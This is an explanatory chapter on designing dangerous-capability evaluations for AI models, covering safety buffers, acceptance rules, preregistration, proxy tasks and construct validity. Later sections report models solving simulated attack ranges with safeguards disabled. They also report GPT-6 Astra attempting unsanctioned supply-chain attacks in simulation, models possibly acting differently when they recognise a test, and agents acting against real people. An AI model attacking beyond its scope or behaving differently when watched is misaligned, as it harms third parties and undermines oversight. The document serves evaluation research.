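Building safeguards takes time, so a developer that waits until a model crosses the capability threshold will start too late. Developers therefore use a safety buffer, a margin that triggers a warning before the model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind included one in its first safety framework, in 2024, to cover the time between rounds of tests.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, explains how developers set such a margin. They measure it in months or in "effective compute", which adjusts the computing power used in training for improvements in algorithms. They then choose a result on a set of evaluations that would indicate a model is that far from the threshold. Graded scores are more useful than a pass or fail because the developer needs to see a model approaching the threshold.

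How large the buffer must be depends on the testing schedule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer runs its tests every three months and needs three months to prepare safeguards. A model could reach the alarm level the day after a test. The developer would find out three months later, and the safeguards would be ready three months after that. So the developer has to set the alarm level at the ability that models show about six months before they reach the threshold.

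If success rates in the insider example were doubling every three months, a threshold of 10% would require an alarm at 2.5%. This would make the test longer, because concluding that a model's success rate is below 2.5% takes 119 failures in a row, compared with 29 for the 10% threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose, designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the buffer to seem adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. The framework's account of alert thresholds does not give the size of the buffer, so outsiders can't check whether it is adequate.

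A buffer may also have to allow for discoveries after release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users often find better prompts and tools within months, and recommends either leaving room for such improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

### Whether the tests would notice

A buffer only helps if the tests can detect an AI system that has passed the alarm level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It puts danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and gives each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which the available tests detect that a system has reached it. The evaluator's estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the sensitivity is a constant s and the system is a distance d past the threshold, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing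 is e^(−sd).

In their illustrations, the threshold is at level 5. If sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, there is about an 8% chance that the tests have not detected the crossing by the time the system reaches level 10. If the evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to about 40%. A team with four times the sensitivity below level 6 misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, because its tests catch most crossings early. But if the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both teams miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

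Putting nearly all the effort into tests for extreme danger also works badly, because evaluators then greatly underestimate the danger until systems are past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Gekker and colleagues likewise advise testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

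The figures are only illustrations, and the model assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, though real proxy tasks do. In the pathogen example, 320 of the 510 models that passed were incapable, so an evaluator who treated every pass as a detection would be wrong more often than right. Another strong assumption is that all the relevant danger can be measured on one scale.

### Measures that should not be added together

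Evaluators usually have several measures in different units. For example, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial language models on chemical and biological hazards and reported three results for each. The knowledge score estimates a model's ability from multiple-choice questions, adjusted for each question's difficulty. The defence score rates how well the model resists an automated attacker that keeps changing its approach during a conversation. The harm result consists of two numbers, which measure how often the model does not comply with dangerous requests and how usable its answers are when it does.

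Jin and colleagues do not add these up because the units have nothing in common. In an invented example, model A scores 1 for knowledge and 60 out of 100 for how usable its answers are to an attacker, while model B scores 2 and 55. The totals are 61 and 57, so A looks more dangerous. If the evaluator marks the usability of the same answers out of 10 instead, the totals are 7 and 7.5, and B looks more dangerous.

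A total score would also have hidden these findings. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and when models with strong defences did comply, their answers were no less usable. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but defence improved in only some.

The acceptance rule should therefore set a condition for each measure. For example, a developer worried about theft might guard a model closely whenever its knowledge score is above a certain level, regardless of its defence score, because a thief could remove the safeguards. A developer deciding only whether to offer the model through its own website would have more reason to count the defence score.

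The conditions also have to specify who scores the answers. Jin and colleagues used an AI judge only to compare models. The judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. An evaluator could not apply a cut-off meant for experts' scores to the judge's scores.

### Writing the rule before the test

An evaluator who chooses the numbers after seeing the result can often get whichever answer they want, as the pathogen example showed. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this with preregistration, publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI agents need it even more than experiments on people, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the experimenter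 can vary the prompt, the model version, the settings and the handling of refusals.

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by reporting only one combination.

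A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to search for a failure in the same way. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. A team on a tight deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify doing so. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) similarly warns that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias. Setting a rule in advance also forces its writers to face the trade-off between blocking safe systems and allowing risky ones.

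An evaluator who preregisters can still try many prompts. Good elicitation requires it, and if the question is whether a model can do something at all, its best attempts matter most. But the best of 50 prompts may have scored highest by luck. The rule should fix how much effort goes into the search, and the evaluator should then test the best prompt on fresh tasks. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, along with the main outcome, the decision rule and the treatment of refusals. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, evaluators record what performance they expected and which deviations from the plan they will allow.

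For the insider example, a short rule might read: "After two weeks of elicitation on practice tasks, we will give the model 119 new tasks from a fixed pool. If it fails them all, we will treat its success rate as below the alert level of 2.5% for the next three months. If it succeeds on at least one, we will start preparing safeguards and run a trial with software developers. If it succeeds on 12 or more, we will restrict it immediately. If it refuses a task, we will repeat the task with a version that does not refuse." If publishing the rule would reveal too much, the evaluator could give it to an outside auditor instead.

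### Changing the rule later

Some changes to a written rule are legitimate. An example comes from *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a preregistered study of simulated economies of AI agents. The researchers set a rule with three possible verdicts: a pass, a clear negative, and an inconclusive result for which they had to name the obstacle and say what would remove it.

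They amended their plans three times. One amendment was needed because a model's provider did not accept a setting that controls randomness, another corrected two inconsistencies in the specification, and the last dealt with faults that a preliminary check had caught. They published each amendment before the runs it governed, so readers can see what changed and that the results of those runs could not have influenced the change.

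If an evaluator finds a fault after seeing the results, such as scoring software that marked correct answers wrong, they should fix the fault, rerun the test and report both sets of results. If the threat has changed, they should write a new rule for the next test.

Google's alert thresholds are a harder case. When a model reaches one, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, its framework allows it to update the alert threshold. This is reasonable up to a point, since an alarm that goes off for every new model stops being useful. But Google makes the change after seeing the result, and it has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable.

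An OpenAI policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an internal advisory group discretion over when to request deeper evaluations of a model that may be nearing a critical threshold.

This kind of discretion is easier to trust if the decision relies on new evidence rather than a reinterpretation of the test that raised the concern. It also helps if the people deciding are not the ones who want to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the assessment team from the development team for this reason.

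Tightening a rule late is less worrying than loosening it late, because a missed hazard does much more harm than an unnecessary restriction. If testers find a dangerous ability that the rule does not cover, the decision-maker can restrict the model that day, while a proposal to relax the rule can wait for the next test.

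## Replacing the hazardous act with a safe task

After writing the claim and the acceptance rule, the evaluator can choose the tasks. The four main ways to replace a hazardous act with a safe task are to ask questions about the act, assign the same kind of work on something harmless, test the required skills one at a time, and run the whole act in a simulation.

The evaluator must also decide who attempts the task. In a taxonomy of biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks and red-team exercises, which test the model, from controlled studies, which measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps people. Many safe tasks can be used in either kind of test.

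### Asking questions about the hazard

The best-known knowledge test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It draws on academic and professional experts and consists of multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273 questions), chemistry (408) and computer security. The questions cover dual-use knowledge, which has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a weapon.

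Like other easy proxies, knowledge tests are mainly good for ruling out a capability. WMDP stopped being useful for this when ordinary models began to do well on it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for Code World Model (a fairly small programming model from Meta) and three 2025 models that anyone could already download. All four scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions, though none was among the strongest models when the report came out in May 2026. If even these models have the knowledge, the benchmark can't show that a leading model lacks it.

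Evaluators have since added harder questions about practical laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. In BioLP-Bench, the model gets a laboratory procedure with a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and has to find the mistake and explain it in its own words. The same four models scored 24% to 41% on the virology test and 12.5% to 25% on BioLP-Bench. Human experts score only 22% on the virology test, so all four models outscored them, though a reader without that baseline would probably take 24% for a failure.

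The format of the questions matters too. On Meta's own test of the knowledge needed for laboratory work on dangerous biological agents, the models got about 70% to 77% of the questions right when there was one correct answer, but only 29% to 42% when there were several. Some of the gap may be because the two sets contain different questions, but guessing also helps much less when there are several correct answers.

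The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses open-ended questions. Experts write the marking schemes, a language model applies them, and AISI calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Knowledge tests are limited because someone who understands the subject has already worked out what to ask. A novice whose experiment has failed might describe the problem badly or not notice that anything went wrong. AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. This would make the questions more realistic, but the tests would still leave out everything a person has to do by hand.

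Knowledge tests are a good choice when an evaluator must screen many models quickly or expects a model to fail. AISI has been piloting a system that starts with a few days of automated tests. Concerning or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of more tailored testing, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of work that can include studies of people using the model.

### Setting the same work on something harmless

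A harmless analogue keeps the work involved in the hazardous act but replaces the dangerous material or the victim, as the firefighters' test used a dummy instead of a person. Meta built its BioProtocol Proxy this way with an outside partner, Frontier Design Group, and other experts.

The designers began with 15 low-risk organisms whose properties resemble those of dangerous ones. For each organism, specialists wrote detailed step-by-step laboratory protocols for acquiring it, producing it and scaling up production. They added variants for different methods and conditions, for a total of 60 protocols. The final test has 400 multiple-choice questions about the protocols, which ask the model to predict what comes next, correct the order of the steps or identify a missing step.

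Qwen3-Coder scored 51.0%, gpt-oss-120b 50.3%, Llama 4 Maverick 46.0% and Code World Model 43.6%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance.

It is hard to tell whether 50% is a good score, because Meta doesn't give a human score for comparison. Meta instead compares Code World Model with models that people could already download. Code World Model did no better on the tests, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. The results support this claim about marginal risk reasonably well, but they would not support a claim that the model is safe in absolute terms. And if every developer compares its new model with the latest ones available, each release can look harmless while the models as a group become steadily more capable.

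A safe task can stand in for a hazardous one if it is difficult in the same ways. This condition could fail if the harmless organisms used in the safe task are easier to grow or better documented than the dangerous ones. A high score would then overstate what the model could do with a dangerous organism, but a low score would still help rule out the capability.

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse analogues less often, which would make analogues better tests of ability. However, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that gpt-oss-120b still refused 3% to 4% of the questions in Meta's two proxy tests.

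The BioProtocol Proxy replaces both the organism and the laboratory work, because the task is to pick a missing step from a list, not to carry it out. Evaluators can instead replace only the organism, as one laboratory trial did by having participants work with a harmless virus. That gives better evidence about practical help but costs far more.

An analogue works well when the danger comes from the material or the target and the skill itself is ordinary. It is a bad choice for testing whether a model could help make an organism more dangerous, because practising that skill on a harmless organism could make that organism harmful.

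### Testing one skill at a time

To copy itself to other computers without permission, an AI system would need several skills, such as obtaining computing power and copying the files that make up the model. AISI tests such skills separately in controlled settings. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in these settings does not mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

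No single test of this kind includes the whole act, so a model that passes one has not copied itself anywhere it shouldn't. Evaluators can also see which skills are improving and which are still missing, and this can warn a developer long before any model could perform the whole act.

To design such tests, the evaluator needs a list of the steps in the hazardous process. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum lists ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification (increasing the attack's effects). An evaluator who tests only the design stage can't tell whether a model would get stuck at the building stage.

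Scores on separate steps do not show how likely a model is to complete the whole act. Suppose an act has ten steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it gets three independent tries at each step, it fails all three with probability 0.1^3, or 0.1%, so it completes all ten steps with probability 0.999^10, or about 99%.

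The separate steps have the same scores in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the attacker can notice a failure and try again, which a test of a single step usually doesn't measure. One failure might end a break-in, as in the insider example, but in a laboratory it might only waste a week and some materials.

As with repeated runs of one test, the tries at a step may not be independent, and extra tries then help much less. Even with one try per step, scores of 90% on each of ten steps are compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 90%. If the same 10% of runs failed at every step, the model would complete the act 90% of the time. If every run failed at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly across the steps, the model would never complete the act.

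Average scores can hide a bottleneck. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, its average is about 90%. But it completes the whole act only 9% of the time with one try per step, and 27% of the time with three. An evaluator should therefore report the score for each step as well as the average.

Real tests also show that a model can complete many steps of an attack without completing the whole attack. Meta tested its four models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. When a model failed an intermediate step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it attempt the next one. On average, the models completed 41% to 54% of the steps, but none fully compromised any machine.

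Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar gap for a much stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on Irregular's separate challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52% on those in evading detection. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Difficulty evading detection might have held it back, but the separate scores aren't enough to establish this.

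### When failing one part rules out the whole

If every route to the harm goes through a particular step, a model can't complete the whole act more often than it completes that step. A model that manages the step in 1% of attacks can complete at most 1% of attacks, however good it is at the other steps. An evaluator who finds such a step can test it intensively and may not need to test the more dangerous ones.

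The inference fails if there is another route. For example, a model that can't rent computing power might have a human accomplice do it. If that route works in 30% of cases, the 1% limit on the original route is almost irrelevant.

AISI accidentally discovered another route through Zero Energy, a simulated company network for which it published results in December 2026. The designers expected models to break into the external machines before they could reach the protected internal ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error let the models skip that step. An evaluator who had tested only that step and seen a model fail it would have wrongly concluded that the model could not get any further.

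Even without such errors, generalising from one weak skill is risky. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of computer security, so low performance in one area doesn't show how much the model could help in others. To rule out the whole act, the evaluator has to explain why nobody could avoid, buy or outsource the missing part. If they can't, they should treat the model's failure as a sign of where the bottleneck may be and keep looking for other routes.

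Testing the parts separately works well for tracking progress, finding bottlenecks and studying an act too dangerous to stage in full, but it poorly estimates how often a system would succeed from start to finish.

### Staging the whole act in a simulation

A full simulation tests whether a system can carry its work from one step to the next, recover from mistakes and finish the task. Evaluators use full simulations mostly in computer security, where they can build a cyber range, a private network for practising attacks.

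AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line*, an article on the developer site DEV, reports that AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours, and that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows a model's progress before it can complete the whole attack.

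OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tests of narrow skills, slightly more than Mythos Preview. The narrow tests alone would have shown little about how rarely either model finished the attack.

By May, a later saved version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, which could not check the figure against AISI's own page. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck. If it was real, it might have required only a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, raising the completion rate from 30% to 60% would require raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4%. Testing the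 steps separately would take hundreds of attempts to detect such a small change.

AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Success is more convincing because the model has to discover its own way in, but failure is harder to interpret because the designers can't be sure that there was one.

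Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut one other run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

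These results are strong evidence that the two newer models can compromise this network without human help. How far they apply to real companies depends on what the simulation left out, and Help Net Security lists several omissions. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on the cloud services that most organisations now use. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

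AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description is reasonable for the models' ability inside this network, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve their performance. But the models might do worse against real companies, where a security team could notice the attack and stop it.

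The configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. This narrowed the claim further, because the current results mainly support a conclusion about an attacker who already has some access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

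### Simulating the surroundings with language models

A simulation can use language models in place of real software. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (September 2026) had other language models write the response to each of the tested model's actions. They gave the tested model a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and counted how often it attempted a supply-chain attack, even though nobody had asked it to attack other people's software. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target relies on.

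GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. They had turned off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. They also added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions then fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing.

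This test measures what a model tends to do, so it is what Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation. It provides much weaker evidence about capability, because a language model decided whether each action worked, and the attack might have failed against real software. A cyber range built from real software gives better evidence of what a model can do, while a simulation written by language models lets researchers try many scenarios without giving the model anything real to damage. That protection matters because AI agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in one of AISI's earlier tests, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

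The method's main weakness is simulation awareness, the possibility that a model behaves differently because it notices that its surroundings aren't real. Souly and colleagues tried to reduce this by letting the simulating model go back and correct its mistakes. They still think simulation awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. A model might be more willing to break rules if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less willing if it thinks it is being watched.

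A follow-up in November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it covered sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. The behaviour therefore looks less peculiar to one company's models, but the models may have recognised the simulation, which could have influenced the results.

### Choosing a proxy and deciding where to stop

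The claim should determine which kind of proxy to use.

| Claim | Suitable proxy | Evidence that would support the claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows too little to guide a novice | Difficult questions with a human baseline | A clear failure after good elicitation | Whether the questions cover the knowledge a novice needs |
| The model could help with work on a dangerous material | The same work on a harmless analogue | Success on tasks that are difficult in the same ways | Whether the dangerous material is harder to work with |
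| The model gives people more help than existing tools | A harmless analogue that people attempt with and without the model | Better results in the group with the model | Whether real attackers resemble the participants |
| The model can't complete the act because it lacks a necessary skill | A separate test of that skill | Repeated failure, with no way around the skill | Whether there is a route nobody has thought of |
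| The model can complete the act on its own | A full simulation with real software | Success from start to finish | Whether real defences would stop it |
| The model might attempt the act without being asked | A simulation with no real systems in reach | Attempts in realistic scenarios | Whether the model would do the same outside the simulation |

The evaluator can decide how close the task should come to the hazard by separating what makes the act difficult from what makes it harmful. The task should keep as much of the difficulty as the claim requires and remove the harm. A private network often makes this possible for computer attacks. When the claim is about making a pathogen more dangerous, the difficult part is also the harmful part, so the evaluator should stop before it, record what the task left out, and rely on other evidence for the rest of the claim.

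To check a proposed task, an evaluator can imagine that the system succeeds and a stranger obtains everything it produced. If this would bring the stranger closer to causing the harm, the evaluator should choose a safer task unless they can keep the results secure.

The evaluator should stop even earlier if a more realistic task would add cost and danger but couldn't change the developer's decision. This is the case when a model fails an easier test clearly enough to satisfy the acceptance rule, or does so well on it that the developer will restrict the model anyway.

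## Checking that the safe task stands for the hazard

An evaluator has to check a proxy task's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A fire service can check its dummy-dragging test by following the recruits it hires and seeing whether those who dragged the dummy fastest also do best in real fires. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't do this, because nobody will let AI models help with real attacks to find out whether the models with the best proxy scores cause the most harm.

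Evaluators therefore rely on indirect checks. They can ask experts about the task's content, find out whether the task is hard for the same reasons as the hazard, compare it with other proxies, and see whether it predicts real outcomes that are safe to observe.

### Criterion and construct

How much checking a proxy needs depends on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as a model's accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is abstract, and people can measure it only through indirect signs.

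Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it will also do well on textbook problems is about a criterion, and anyone who doubts it can test the model on those problems. Much more support is needed to claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. That claim is about a construct, and human reasoning includes abilities that Olympiad problems barely test, such as common sense.

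When evaluators measure one criterion to make a claim about another, Salaudeen and colleagues want evidence that the first predicts the second. If evaluators can't measure the second criterion, and no accepted substitute exists, they have to base their argument on a construct that connects the two.

Whether a novice with a chatbot could make a dangerous pathogen is a criterion, because someone could in principle watch the novice try. Since nobody may run that test, the evaluator has to rely on a construct, such as the ability to guide a novice through virology work. The evaluator then has to argue that the safe task measures this ability and that the ability would make the difference in a real attack. Even if the task measures the ability very well, the second claim can be false, for instance if attackers mostly fail because they can't get the materials.

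Psychologists support claims about constructs by checking that tests of the same construct agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different constructs agree less (discriminant validity). They also draw up a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to each other and to observations. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, AI evaluation still lacks an explicit map of this kind.

They also point out that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. A high score on multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, even if it is weak evidence that the model could coach a beginner.

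### Checks that do not require the hazardous act

Having experts read the tasks takes less work than any other check. They judge whether the tasks cover what an attacker would need and leave out what an attacker wouldn't. Epoch AI did something similar in June 2025 for the three biological benchmarks that AI developers reported most often. It considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative because the questions test tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. It thought the questions in WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark, were more like a science quiz. The research organisation FutureHouse designed the third benchmark, LAB-Bench, to test whether a model would be a useful assistant in biology research, not to measure dangerous abilities.

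Experts can disagree, though. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, in which experts differed considerably over how much AI adds to biological risk. If experts can't agree on what would hold an attacker back, their approval of a proxy's content is weak evidence that the proxy represents the hazard.

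Researchers can check for shared bottlenecks by watching people do harmless laboratory work and noting where they get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot of this kind. The researchers had participants attempt a complex procedure common in biological research. Some participants had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and others had only the internet. The pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, but the researchers think direct observation is useful for more than testing a hypothesis. Through it, they found several points in people's use of the model where controls might limit misuse.

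An evaluator can compare observations like these with what the proxy tests. If participants mostly got stuck on handling equipment, a written test of laboratory knowledge doesn't measure their main obstacle. The observations won't reveal obstacles that only an attacker faces, such as buying supplies without attracting attention.

Agreement between proxies is easier to measure than to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers wanted to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores barely differed and four because the results depended too much on answer format.

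Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge generally agreed, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other, so the two labels did not correspond to separate abilities. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often agreed only weakly, even under the same label. Desai and colleagues do not take this weak agreement as proof that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently.

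Five biological proxies could agree simply because all five measure general ability. An evaluator can test for this by adding an unrelated measure, such as a mathematics benchmark. If the biological proxies agree with the mathematics benchmark as closely as they do with each other, their agreement is not evidence that they measure anything specific to biology. General ability might still be what helps an attacker, but the evaluator would have to argue for that separately.

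Combining proxies does not solve the problem. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents the organisation's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks into one score. Such an index reduces errors that differ between benchmarks, but not errors that all the benchmarks share.

Two tests can share errors if evaluators score their answers in the same way. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers marked by a language model. In their statistical analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When they grouped the formats into just two, tests marked by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and an expert-marked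 exercise is therefore more convincing than agreement between two tests with the same automated judge.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model has to say who is strong, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. The data are published, so an evaluator with a new proxy could run it on some of the same models and see which benchmarks it most resembles.

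The most persuasive check is whether the proxy predicts a real outcome. A reader of SecureBio's essay on evidence suggests having people work through realistic scenarios with and without a model and write a laboratory protocol, which a trusted practitioner then tries. If the practitioner used harmless material, the evaluator could test whether models' proxy scores correlate with how well the resulting protocols work. The evaluator would still need to argue that the result extends to a dangerous organism and to someone less skilled than the practitioner.

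### How often benchmark makers make these checks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks justified them. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences in machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each benchmark.

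Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions covered concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks only from readily available datasets.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

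The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many dangerous-capability evaluations. Assuming that these tests are better would be risky, since companies have less obligation to explain them.

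Bean and colleagues praise a dangerous-capability evaluation by Mary Phuong and colleagues for using a clear definition to guide task design. Phuong's team also repeated its trials and found that the highest scores came from responses the models rarely gave. A single trial would probably have made the models look incapable of tasks they could do.

### Three assumptions behind a reassuring result

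A developer who concludes that a model is safe because it failed a proxy task is relying on several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* and want regulators to make developers defend them.

These checks assume that the evaluator has considered every relevant route to the harm. Epoch AI's analysis concentrates on language models, but at the end it mentions biological design tools as a possible counterexample. These are AI systems, such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, that specialise in molecules such as proteins. Epoch notes that one could expect language models mainly to spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools could make the worst harms worse. An evaluator who only tests whether a chatbot can teach a novice would get the same reassuring result whether or not an expert could do more damage with a design tool.

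The developer also assumes that a model that fails the proxy task would fail the hazardous one. This is false whenever an attacker doesn't need the ability that the proxy tests. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find errors that its designers planted in published laboratory protocols. As Epoch points out, a real attacker could get the correct protocol. A model that finds none of the planted errors might therefore still help that attacker.

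A model can also fail a proxy for reasons unrelated to the ability. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier collection of language-model benchmarks, for three models both teams had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on the four format-sensitive ones. This is probably because the HELM team showed the models examples of how to answer and Desai's team did not. Three models are very few for a correlation, but the explanation is plausible and easy to check by reading the failed answers.

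The third assumption concerns precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Developers who rely on them assume that a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, and that enough time passes between the two for someone to act. SecureBio gives an example of how the assumption about time could fail. Benchmark scores tend to improve predictably, but coding agents spread rapidly as soon as they became good enough for many real programming jobs. Their usefulness jumped, even though the underlying ability may have grown steadily. Attackers care about usefulness, so a developer watching the scores could have misjudged how much time was left.

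A six-month safety buffer provides the full six months only if the precursor appears at least that long before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two could appear together because the same underlying improvement produces both.

They think developers might be able to justify a proxy for misuse by people, provided that evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no way yet to justify one for an AI system acting alone, because it might cause harm by methods no human would use and without the skills the proxy tests. They propose that development should stop if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well now, so the rule would probably stop a lot of current work. A regulator who found this too severe could still adopt the first half of the proposal and have outside experts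 review a published list of assumptions.

### Putting a number on similarity

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to calculate how well a proxy represents its target. They describe each task with 18 features. Four concern the thinking involved, such as complexity, six concern fields of knowledge, four concern resources, and four concern risk, such as whether the result can be reversed. Every feature gets a number, and a weight for how much it matters in the field. In their formula, the similarity S between a proxy and a target is:

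S = Σ(w × p × t) / [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

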